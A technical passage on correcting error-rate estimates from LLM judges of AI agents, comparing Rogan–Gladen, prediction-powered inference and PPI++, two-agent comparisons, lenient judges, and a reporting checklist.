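Here n is the number of runs that only the judge has scored, m₁ is the number of labelled runs with an error, and m₀ is the number of labelled runs without one.

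Suppose the developer of the example agent has people label another 200 runs chosen at random, and 60 of them contain an error. The corrected error rate is then 30%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 41%. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the estimate of recall, which is based on only those 60 runs.

The developer could also ignore the judge and count the errors in the 200 labelled runs. That gives an interval from about 24% to 36%, so the correction is less precise than using no judge. To get within 5 points of the true rate, the developer would need about 320 labels without the judge. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, they would need about 730, even if the judge read an unlimited number of runs.

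With a better judge, the correction can beat human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate the judge must be, assuming unlimited judged runs. If recall and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half of the runs contain errors, and about 96% when 5% do. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark.

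Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the interval to less than 10 points. That case is unusually favourable, because the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below it. They recommend starting with about ten labelled cases of each kind, then labelling more of whichever kind contributes more uncertainty. In the running example, about 60% of the labelled runs should contain an error, but such runs are hard to find before anyone has labelled them.

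Measuring the judge itself can take even more work. Measuring a recall of 45% to within 5 points takes about 380 runs that contain an error. If only 5% of runs contain one, people have to read about 7,600 randomly chosen runs to find that many. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct runs, none of which the judge flags.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of whether an agent's failure rate is below a fixed limit. The method converts the limit into a threshold for the share of runs the judge flags, then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge. If the limit is 10%, the example judge should flag 6.3% of runs from an agent that fails exactly 10% of the time. With 200 labelled runs and 1,000 judged runs, the allowance for uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 3.9%. An agent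 with a true failure rate of about 4.4% would then have an even chance of passing.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's flag rate without separate estimates of recall and specificity. It measures the difference between the true error rate and the judge's flag rate on the labelled runs, then adds that difference to the flag rate on the other runs. In the example's labelled runs, people find errors in 30% and the judge flags 14.9%, so PPI adds 15.1 points to the judge's flag rate on the other runs.

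A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = labelled error rate + λ × (flag rate on other runs − flag rate on labelled runs).

Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's influence, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best λ approaches 0 as J does, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples PPI++ is more precise than PPI, which is more precise than Rogan–Gladen. The table shows the results of applying the paper's formulas, and the one from Lee and colleagues, to the example judge with 200 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled runs.

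| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±11 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 points |
| PPI | ±5.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.5 points |

The gain over human labels alone is small. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, suggests using a judge only if the square of its correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The example judge's value is 0.31. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

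Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using two judges and labels for a random 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Each test had only 41 to 49 labels. Those labels alone would give intervals 23 to 26 points wide by the standard formula, so the judges seem to have added almost no information.

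Unlike PPI, Rogan–Gladen can reuse old labels when the error rate changes. PPI requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs being evaluated, or at least to resemble them in both error rate and judge mistakes. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased when the error rate changes, even if the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The next table applies both methods to the example, using the original labels each time.

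| Change since the labelling | True error rate | Flag rate | Rogan–Gladen | PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 14.9% | 30% | 30% |
| Half as many errors, same mix | 15% | 8.5% | 15% | 24% |
| As many errors, mostly subtle | 30% | 8.9% | 16% | 24% |

Neither method is right in the last row. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a developer who can label a fresh random sample from each new version of the agent. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when the developer can't get fresh labels and has good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed.

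### Comparing two agents

A judge's mistakes can distort the comparison between two models more than they distort either model's score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro exam questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
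|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Applying the same error rates to both models made Gemma look 33 points worse than Qwen when it was about 5 points better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. In maths, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, yet applying the same error rates to both models still produced a confident lead for the wrong one.

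Correcting each agent's success rate separately can make both rates more accurate but the gap between them less accurate. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a Qwen agent on 300 web tasks from AgentRewardBench. In one test, the judge's success rates were 5.8 points too low for Claude and 6.5 points too low for Qwen, so Claude's lead was only 0.7 points too large. After correction, Claude's rate was 5.4 points too high and Qwen's was 1.5 points too low. Both errors had shrunk, but Claude's lead was 6.9 points too large.

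They recommend directly estimating the difference between the two agents' success rates. People label both agents' runs on a random sample of 50 tasks, and a PPI++-style formula adjusts the difference using the judge's verdicts on all the tasks. This estimate was more accurate than one based on the 50 labelled pairs alone.

Small samples limit comparisons too. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, a 2026 paper on interactive evaluation, a Rogan–Gladen correction reduced the difference between two conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 points. With a separate LLM rater, the difference was 7.0 points. The interval for the corrected difference included zero, with only 48 labelled cases per condition.

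Comparing a judge's raw scores can mislead even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", for many measures of agreement on numerical scores. One likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant.

### Judges that accept almost everything

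Developers often want a success rate for a new model before anyone has labelled its work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate one from other models' labelled outputs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, then all fourteen judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid.

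Most of the fourteen judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. About a quarter of the invalid feedback was missed by every judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest, rejecting 53.5% of the invalid feedback and 16.2% of the valid feedback.

Because invalid feedback was so rare, even these lenient judges had low precision. With a recall of 25% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, only about a third of a judge's flags would be right.

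The table shows how far each method's estimate of a model's share of valid feedback was from the human figure.

| Method | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 points |
| Rejection by any four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 points |
| Regression, no labelled models | 15.8 points |
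| Regression, five labelled models | 1.2 points |

The worst single estimate came from a judge that was too strict. It estimated Qwen Coder Plus's success rate at 75.2%, but people had accepted 92.8% of the model's feedback. Majority voting did badly at first because 9.7% of verdicts were missing or unusable, and these counted against the feedback, which needed eight "valid" votes to pass.

A minority veto lets any four judges reject an item. It raised recall from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. At those rates, it would reject about 6.5% of the feedback, close to the true error rate of 7.5%, because its false alarms nearly offset the errors it misses. But only about 36% of its rejections would be correct. Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose four as the threshold, so the veto might do less well on new data.

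Their regression extends the reasoning behind Rogan–Gladen to many judges at once. If a model's feedback is valid with probability g, and a judge accepts valid feedback with probability a and rejects invalid feedback with probability r, the judge should accept a share

g·a + (1 − g)(1 − r)

of that model's feedback. Fourteen models and fourteen judges give 196 observed shares and 42 unknown values. The regression finds the values that best fit these shares while staying close to the ones measured with human labels. It gives the most weight to matching each judge's measured recall on invalid feedback.

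The maximum error of 1.2 points is an average over six predictions, because with five labelled models only one is left to predict each time. The 2.8 points for the minority veto is the largest of six errors, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A low error was also easier to achieve because the models were very similar, with five of the six producing 92.8% to 95.4% valid feedback. Predicting each model's figure as the average of the other five, without using any judge, would give an average error of 2.3 points.

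The regression also assumes that a judge has the same recall and specificity for every model's work. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. The assumption fails badly in Fiedler's biology results, and it also fails for the GPT-4 judge that caught far more of Llama 2's errors than of its own.

### What a report on a judge should give

In a checklist for reporting judge-based scores, Fiedler recommends giving recall, specificity and J with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when these look poor. The list below adds what a reader needs to assess a judge of agents.

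| What to report | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Counts of all four outcomes, with the positive class named | Reading recall for successes as recall for errors |
| Recall for each type of error, and how common each type is | Expecting a judge that catches crashes to catch subtle errors |
| False-alarm rate and the number of correct runs tested | Treating zero false alarms in a small test as proof of perfect precision |
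| Precision at the error rate expected in use | Relying on precision from a test set with unusually many errors |
| J, or paired discrimination for planted errors | Crediting a judge that flags correct runs just as often |
| Which agent produced the runs, and when | Applying old error rates to an agent that makes different mistakes |
| Who or what supplied the labels, and how often labellers disagreed | Correcting towards a reference that misses the same errors |
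| The judge's model, instructions, view and threshold | Mistaking a change in the judge for a change in the agent |
| How many verdicts were missing, and how they were counted | Mistaking formatting failures for approvals or objections |
| Whether the runs used to choose the judge were separate from those used to test it | Reporting a result that is partly luck, which Feng and colleagues warn against |
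| The raw flag rate, the corrected rate with its interval, and the method | Presenting the judge's opinion as the agent's success rate |
| For comparisons, J for each agent and an interval for the difference | Declaring a winner because the judge was stricter with one agent |
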